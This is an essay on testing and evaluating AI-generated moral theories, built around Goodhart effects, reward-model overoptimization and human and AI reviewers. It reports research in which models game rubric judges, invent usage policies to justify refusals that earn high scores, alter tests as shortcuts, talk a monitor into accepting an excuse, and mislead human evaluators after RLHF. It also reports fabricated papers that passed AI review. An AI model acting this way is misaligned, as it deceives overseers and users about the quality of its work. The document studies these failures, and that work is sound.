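Evaluators could borrow this method. They could give a generator a set of conditions that philosophers have proved incompatible, ask for a theory that meets as many as possible, and tell it to say so if no theory can meet them all. If the generator claimed complete success, the evaluators would know something had gone wrong before reading the theory. Impossibility theorems are useful here because they give the test a definite right answer, which is rare in moral philosophy.

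The famous theorems would be a poor choice because they are probably in a model's training data, so it could reproduce the expected reply. Evaluators would need new combinations of conditions, or old ones in unfamiliar terms. They would also have to be sure that the task was impossible. Zhong and colleagues tested their repair jobs with the known correct solutions and with no solution at all. They discarded 8.8% of the versions with one wrong answer because the tests accepted one of these. The lexical theory shows that a task in ethics can also be wrongly thought impossible. A generator that had found this theory would have met all five conditions legitimately, but evaluators who trusted the theorem would have accused it of cheating.

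A good result would show only that the generator admits when it can't do what it was asked. Its theories could still be false.

A deeper difference between the two fields is that programmers can check a test against the written task. If a function is supposed to report whether a number is prime and a test expects it to return false for 7, the test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues could therefore count every altered test as a shortcut. Moral philosophers have no written task behind their conditions, which are themselves much of the evidence about what a good theory would be like. When the conditions conflict, philosophers can't look up which one to discard, and rewriting one may be the right thing to do.

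This makes gaming harder to identify. Even in software, the Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for shortcuts caught 86–89% on the short problems but only 42–65% on the repair jobs. In one case, an agent wrote code that contradicted its task, and the monitor accepted its excuse that it was preserving compatibility with older versions. Philosophical justifications for changing a condition would be subtler, and some would be correct.

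### Machine-checked proofs

Proof checking is one kind of test that does resist this pressure well. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the checker itself has a fault, a gap in the argument makes the proof fail, however fluent the surrounding prose. AI systems now prove major mathematical theorems, and people could also use them for proofs in moral philosophy. Many of these proofs are simple by mathematical standards. The hard part is finding a revealing set of conditions, which a machine could search for on a large scale.

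Even experts' proofs would be worth checking. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, by Thomas, shortens Arrhenius's proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the five-condition theorem. As Thornley explains, Arrhenius's version of weak quality addition let the number of terrible lives depend on the existing population. The proof needs one number that works for every existing population, which is a slightly stronger condition. A proof checker would have rejected the original step. Thornley thinks the stronger condition is still plausible, but a proof checker could not have established that.

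Definitions raise the same difficulty. Stated informally, several of Arrhenius's conditions concern people who are "slightly" worse off. To make the proof precise, his exact versions refer instead to neighbouring levels on a scale of welfare. If the lexical theory is right, the difference between two neighbouring levels can be the loss of all one's autonomy, which is not a slight loss. The proof would still be valid, but its conditions would no longer be the same as the plausible informal ones.

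The choice of premises gives a developer even more freedom. Huemer reads the argument about A, A+ and Z as a proof of the repugnant conclusion. An opponent can assume the conclusion is false and use the same reasoning to prove that one of his three conditions is false. A checker would accept both proofs. A developer could always get a valid proof of a preferred theory by choosing suitable premises, if necessary including the theory itself.

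Reviewers would notice something that crude, but they might not notice if a generator had tried thousands of sets of premises and kept one that sounded innocent and implied its developer's preferred theory. Because of the optimizer's curse, the search would also tend to select premises that reviewers overrate. Rewarding the number of valid proofs wouldn't help, because a generator could produce endless special cases of known theorems.

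A checked proof is most useful when reviewers also know how the generator chose its premises. If it tried 5,000 sets of premises, and 40 implied the developer's theory while 60 implied its opposite, the reviewers should see all 100 proofs.

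## Measuring overoptimization with a known standard

Unlike proof checkers, reviewers who judge quality make mistakes that a theory generator could exploit. To measure how far an AI system exploits these mistakes, researchers need a second score to treat as correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built one for ordinary instructions to a language model. Later studies of *overoptimization* (pushing a proxy so far that the target stops improving or gets worse) mostly follow their design.

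### A large model in the place of people

AI companies often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and counted an answer as good if this model scored it highly. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters then learned to predict the labels.

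The researchers optimized answers against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score throughout. They used two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training makes the language model more likely to write answers with high proxy scores.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the proxy picked a fairly good one about a pothole. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold score rose smoothly and then declined while the proxy score kept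 rising.

### The two curves

To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from those of the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. Let d be its square root, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model. The curves that fitted best were:

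- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the gold score gains from optimization, and β reflects how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers.

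| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In the simple model of moral theories with random test errors, the winner's true quality was still rising at a million candidates. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of random error can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

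With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores to best-of-n sampling only at a much larger KL divergence, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

The formulas also accurately predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

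### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved a proxy substantially, but training it four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize more. It started out better and gained less from optimization, but both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who plans to use a very capable theory generator. But they tested only two sizes, both small by today's standards, and they warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its proxy could break the pattern.

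Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Collecting new labels during training looks more promising. If developers use them to retrain the proxy k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula implies a gain of βd log k in the final gold score. Retraining does not reduce losses from random error.

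### Written rubrics and model judges

Many developers now replace the single reward score with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. This lets developers train models on tasks without checkable answers, such as giving medical advice.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models checked the criteria that each judge newly credited as training progressed. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges mostly made mundane errors, such as crediting an answer that met half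 of a two-part criterion.

Using a stronger judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. In medicine, when the panel graded by the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of questions. When the panel graded without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91).

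Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics tend to reward. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and they trained only once in each configuration.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with a different gold judge. In their medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. To counter this, they ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without this remedy, and 16.4 points when they dropped about half the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026)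 describes a complementary approach of repairing a rubric's defects before training begins.

All of this relies on the gold judge being roughly right. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how that assumption can fail. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, then trained models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score straight away, the gold score eventually fell, as in the familiar pattern. When they reasoned first, the resulting models earned very high gold scores, but the researchers read the answers and found that the scores were misleading.

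The models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and then add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On a creative-writing benchmark, it gave a small model a win rate of about 90% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anyone who had looked only at the graph would have seen both scores rising together and concluded that there was no overoptimization. (People can also reward answers that only look good, so human raters aren't automatically a better gold standard.)

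### When errors ruin selection

Whether a fall happens depends on the errors. Harder selection keeps improving quality if the error is independent of quality and has thin tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare, as on a bell curve. If the error has heavy tails, very large errors are much more common. An enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, so it is weak evidence of quality.

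El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how severe Goodhart effects can be when quality has an upper limit and the errors have heavy tails. Even if scores and quality have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995, which is closer than any panel of ethicists will come to agreeing with the moral truth, or even with one another.

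Real errors may not have the heavy tails that would make those figures alarming. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a trained model can have a huge proxy score and be no better than the starting model, even if the two barely differ. However, the scores of the two open reward models they examined looked thin-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors were not independent of quality.

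Kwa and colleagues give an example in which this dependence is enough to make selection fail, even with thin tails and errors that average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The test scores options exactly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, but adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre options in between. Options that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average about 0.32. Quality above 4 is so rare that nearly all options with scores that high are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

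*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* names the possible outcomes. The effect is benign if the link between score and quality fades among the top scorers but quality still rises towards its maximum. It is weak if quality levels off below its maximum, and strong if quality falls to its minimum. When quality and error both follow bell curves, the effect is benign as long as quality varies more than error, even if the two are correlated.

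That guarantee no longer holds when error varies more than quality. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 9, with a covariance of −2, so that error tends to raise the scores of worse theories more. The best estimate of a theory's quality is then minus one sixth of its score. The top scorer among 1,000 theories would have an average quality of −1.3, which is worse than about 90% of the theories.

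The same paper has an example with heavy-tailed errors in which quality collapses faster when the tail is lighter. So predicting the outcome requires knowing how the errors relate to quality, not just their size and shape.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from results like these that nobody can say in advance where optimization starts to do harm. They argue that nobody can write a formula for what people really want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can calculate how the proxy's errors behave. They think a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimization, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

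The first part of the argument is convincing for moral theories, whose true quality is even harder to write down than people's wishes. The claim about the default is weaker, because the mathematical results cover particular families of errors, and not knowing which family applies is no evidence that the worst one does.

Also, a breaking point might be easy to estimate or notice even if no one can calculate it from first principles. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for setting the limit on optimization from the amount of data. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimization should therefore stop when the KL divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula closely fitted the paper's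 experiments.

Under this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The rule also suggests a rough limit on searching for moral theories. If reviewers had compared 200 pairs of theories, Aouad and colleagues' upper bound would stop rising at about 1,100 candidates. That figure is generous, because the bound assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, apart from random noise. It also assumes that each candidate's quality is unrelated to the others'.

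Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing it. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main experiments, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score could not be used as a warning because it was still rising at or near the end of training.

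But researchers could only tell that these methods work by comparing their results with a gold score or a trusted panel. In ethics they would have to trust the methods without that check, so a weaker form of Maier and colleagues' worry remains.

Their recommendation is also hard to apply, because a developer who doesn't know where the breaking point is doesn't know where to set the limit either. The best argument for stopping early is that it sacrifices little of the possible gain. In the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the distance to the peak still gives three quarters of the greatest possible gain, whatever the values of α and β. In the table's example, choosing among 100 answers instead of 1,400 loses only 6% of that gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore search much less than the budget allows.

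### What carries over to moral theories

The rubric results are probably the most relevant. A rubric for moral theories might include criteria such as covering duties to animals, replying to the objection that the theory demands too much, and saying something about future generations. A theory can meet each of these criteria by adding material. It is much harder to list the subtle ways an argument can go wrong, such as using "worth living" in two senses. If the medical results carry over to moral theories, training on this rubric would produce long theories that address every topic with less careful arguments about each. This is an analogy, but the suspected mechanism isn't specific to medicine.

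Nobody can fit α and β for moral theories without a gold score, and Gao and colleagues' values can't serve as estimates because changing just the proxy's size altered them.

Moral theories are in a worse position in one respect, because collecting more intuitions can't remove a bias that people share. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment were correct by definition, so the proxies went wrong only because they were small or were trained on too little data, and more labels brought them closer to the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

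### An experiment with a stipulated truth

Researchers could study this extra problem by inventing a moral truth and seeing whether the usual tests lead back to it. The experiment might go as follows:

1. Choose a theory that gives a verdict on every case in some large set, and call it true. Keep it secret from whoever runs the generator.
2. Produce artificial intuitions from its verdicts by adding random mistakes and at least one systematic bias.
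3. Have a theory generator propose theories, and score them on consistency, simplicity and fit with a sample of the intuitions.
4. Increase the selection pressure in stages, by choosing among more candidates or training for longer.
5. At each stage, compare the winning theory's verdicts on fresh cases with those of the true theory.

Suppose the random mistakes affect 10% of intuitions, and the bias reverses the verdict in every case that involves physical contact, which make up 20% of the total. The true theory then matches 74% of the intuitions. A copy with an extra clause that reverses its verdicts on physical contact matches 90%, but is right about only 80% of cases. Light selection would probably help, since most random theories are worse than either. Strong selection would favour the copy, unless the penalty for an extra clause exceeded 16 points. The experiment would show how much selection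 pressure it takes for a real generator to find the clause.

A few researchers have used this kind of design outside ethics. In a deliberately simple simulation of a content recommender, El-Mhamdi and Hoang stipulated the user's true satisfaction, then chose whichever of 100,000 algorithms scored highest on a measure that underestimated addiction. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but that algorithm's true score was only 986, when the best available was 56,539.

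*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because the researchers trained a real language model and introduced the bias themselves. Their judge gave a bonus to answers with an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and they recorded the score without the bonus separately. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight set-ups. On a medical benchmark, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

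The timing varied a lot. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at around step 116, but didn't exploit a bonus for self-praise until step 478. The model exploited features soonest when they already tended to appear in good answers. If the same holds for moral theories, a generator will first exploit biases toward features that usually accompany correct verdicts. Physical contact is a good candidate, since many acts that involve attacking someone's body are wrong.

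The results would depend heavily on which theory was stipulated. Rewarding simplicity would look like an excellent safeguard if the theory were simple, but might do harm if it were a list of seven duties like Ross's. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with several very different theories. They would also have to disguise the cases, because a language model that recognized utilitarianism could name it without learning anything from the intuitions. However, disguising the cases more heavily would make the task less like moral philosophy.

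Even from a well-run version of the experiment, researchers could not learn which moral theory is true, or whether any is. Nor could they learn what biases real intuitions contain, since they would have invented the ones in the experiment. A test that recovered the stipulated theory might still fail against a bias that nobody had thought to include. But researchers could find out whether a test fails even against mild, known biases, which would make it a poor choice for real moral theories, before anyone relied on it.

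## Approval by human and machine reviewers

Researchers can stipulate the truth in an experiment, but nobody can look up whether a real moral theory is true, so a reviewer has to read it and decide whether it is any good. The reviewer could be a member of the public, a philosopher or another AI model, and a developer could train or select a theory generator to win that reviewer's approval.

People approve of an argument partly because it is good and partly because it seems good to them. In ordinary writing, arguments that seem good often are. But when an AI system is optimized for approval, an argument that only seems right is rewarded as much as one that is right, and it may be easier to produce.

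### Training a model for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic experiment on this problem with real people as judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.

The experiment used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program,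 which is roughly how programmers in a pilot study had checked code.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers to the reading task. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with experience in the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

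| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

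Approval becomes much less informative when evaluators accept more wrong answers. Suppose half of all answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being right. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 55%, only slightly above the 50% chance for an answer nobody has evaluated.

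The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators under each reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

Training changed how the models were wrong. Before training, the reading model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments supported the wrong answer throughout, with selective quotations from the passage and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a faulty program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official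 ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the models could improve at the tasks, but training for approval mostly taught them something other than how to do the tasks better.

Wen and colleagues call the result unintended sophistry because no one had asked for deception. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had spotted the output of a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. A developer who checks a theory generator only for deliberate deception could therefore miss this problem.

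The models had only 7 billion parameters each, and the experiment didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Still, the evaluators had an advantage that readers of a moral theory would lack, since the passage contained the answer and the evaluators could run the programs.

### Highly rated moral advice

People often rate AI systems' moral advice highly. The best-known result comes from a 2025 paper by the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues. In their first study, 501 adults rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments slightly above other people's. In the second, The Decoder reports, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to Scientific American, participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. Ratings of how nuanced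 the advice was did not differ significantly.

Ratings of "correct" from 900 people don't establish correctness, and there was no answer key to check them against. Another group of researchers found that language models have a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than people do, and a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" answers that people don't share. One of these researchers told PsyPost that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling", but this doesn't make their advice more sound.

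Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested whether expert raters are harder to impress. They used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all published after the release of GPT-4, the model in the study. They recruited 100 people online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom took part. When raters saw one piece of advice at a time without knowing its source, they found the model's advice about as useful as Appiah's. When they had to choose between the two, they picked the model's 57% of the time.

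The experts picked the model's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts prefer the model's advice, though it gives no sign that they easily see through it.

Raters may prefer GPT-4's moral advice partly because of its style. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students (Dolan, 2024, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to wording. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to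 imitate, to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that their raters still judged the advice and its presentation together.

None of these studies measured ratings before and after training, so they can't show a Goodhart effect. However, training on human feedback is meant to produce high ratings, so these ratings are weaker evidence of moral insight than they would be for models without that training.

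### Experts and an imitation of Daniel Dennett

Specialists have also tried to distinguish a model's philosophical answers from a philosopher's. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five, and succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

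The experts made one of their mistakes because they knew Dennett's work well. Asked whether we could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that existing machines have none and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Eleven of the 25 experts chose the model's answer, that some robots already have beliefs, and only five chose Dennett's. Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the experts remembered the view Dennett had defended for most of his career. He had since become more sceptical about AI, but his later writing was a small part of his work.

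These experts were judging authorship, not quality, but the episode suggests that experts reviewing moral theories may favour one that fits what they already know over one that departs from it for good reason. A generator trained for their approval would then produce skilful versions of familiar positions without any drop in its scores.

### Rating the reasoning

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) recommend that evaluators judge a system's reasoning instead of its verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, and 52 of these compared models' judgments with some reference standard, such as the answers of online workers. Snoswell and colleagues think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems.

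Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a system is reasonable, as we ask of one another. A reasonable agent's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, and it can give adequate reasons for them. It treats morally similar situations alike, and its mistakes are understandable. These standards suit an adviser for people with different moral outlooks. Several incompatible moral theories could meet all of them, so they don't identify the true one, but Snoswell and colleagues aren't trying to find it.

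Someone still has to judge whether the reasons are adequate. Of the 27 papers in the survey that assessed the quality of reasoning, nearly all relied on human raters, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. This matters because, after training, Wen and colleagues' model gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers, and people found them more convincing.

Snoswell and colleagues also hope to collect examples of good moral reasoning, train a verifier to recognize such reasoning, and use the verifier to train better reasoners. Training would then select strongly for high verifier scores, which are a proxy for good moral reasoning. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small model for the quality of its moral arguments, it became more decisive, but its judgments did not improve.

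As a partial safeguard, Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking a justification into steps and comparing each with what human experts do at that step. A reviewer who only has to check whether an argument identifies everyone affected by an act is less likely to be swayed by its eloquence. But a theory can get every step approximately right and still be wrong overall, for example by giving a minor consideration far too much weight.

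### AI-written papers and peer review

Academic journals and conferences judge new arguments by peer review, and AI-written papers have passed it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from 2025. AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system's makers withdrew that paper, as agreed beforehand. Another system, Zochi, wrote a paper that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted, with humans helping to prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers.

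These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because peer review at such conferences is partly random. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees reached different verdicts on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of review would have turned down roughly half of those accepted.

An author who can write papers with little effort can exploit the randomness of review. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 such papers gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer could announce the success and never mention the failures. A developer could do the same with moral theories without knowing anything about the reviewers' weaknesses.

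AI reviewers could handle the volume, but they have their own weaknesses. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with made-up results, using five strategies to make them look convincing. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers. The team first calibrated these reviewers on 200 real ICLR submissions and set two thresholds. The stricter one was the score that came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Papers that reached the looser one had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

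| Method of persuasion | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | Papers on which a reviewer suspected misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements on earlier work | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| A show of precise statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Highly polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
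| A proof with a hidden mistake | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it an acceptable score. o3, which raised concerns most often of the three, did this with 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the method. Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't fix this. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector labelled 67% of the papers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

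Blaming a reviewer for missing invented data is a little unfair, because the text may not reveal it and Jiang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on the same papers. A hidden mistake in a proof is more like a flaw in a moral theory, because an attentive reader could find it in the text. Papers with such mistakes passed the stricter threshold slightly more often than real submissions did.

GPT-5 received no feedback from these reviewers and didn't revise its papers to please them, so there was almost no selection pressure. Training could well raise the acceptance rates, as Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment with self-praising refusals suggests.

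### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which produced evidence against the idea that reviewers are easy to please. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

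Both reviewers rejected the agents' work. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help but drawn large conclusions from small experiments. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. A third run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

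The agents also collected reviews from other AI systems. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this lenient verdict in their final reports.

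So expert readers can reject polished-looking machine work, and some AI reviewers can too. But nobody had trained the agents to win over these reviewers, and their writing was dense enough to put off most readers. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them. The study therefore doesn't test whether the experts could resist arguments optimized to persuade them.

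The result is also limited because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the strict AI reviewer recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

### Whether philosophers should read AI-written philosophy

Nguyen and the other reviewer had spent months on their questions. Most readers of a moral theory have much less time, and Schwitzgebel argues that they should consider who or what wrote it. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, presents his argument and a long discussion by readers.

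Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But people don't have time to check every detail, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. An expert provides such evidence by choosing each word of a text. An expert who only approves a model's text provides less, because it is easy to approve a phrase that one would never have written. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions.

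Before language models, one commenter assumed that a difficult passage by a philosopher would eventually make sense and be worth the effort of working through. The commenter did not have that confidence in a passage by Anthropic's Claude. Text that looked competent used to take a lot of effort to write, so it showed that someone had probably thought hard about it. That connection weakens once a machine can easily produce such text, as Goodhart's law would predict.

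Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a person wrote the paper. Another commenter objected that even the best journals publish papers of very uneven quality and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any reviewer. Miller's point also depends on journals maintaining their standards during a flood of submissions. Patrick Lin worried about such a flood, in which people using AI produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

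A ban would be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky noted that without a public way to verify human authorship, editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own hunches. When Matthew Braham's colleagues took a test in telling AI-written hotel reviews from human ones, they scored between 53% and 66%. (Someone else scored 75% and objected that short, formulaic reviews make the test too hard.)

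Braham also asked why philosophers shouldn't check AI-written arguments, as mathematicians do. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, others immediately began checking it. Lin answered that most philosophical claims can't be checked this way. Braham replied that some can, such as the claim that two principles are equivalent or that a position amounts to the one it was meant to avoid.

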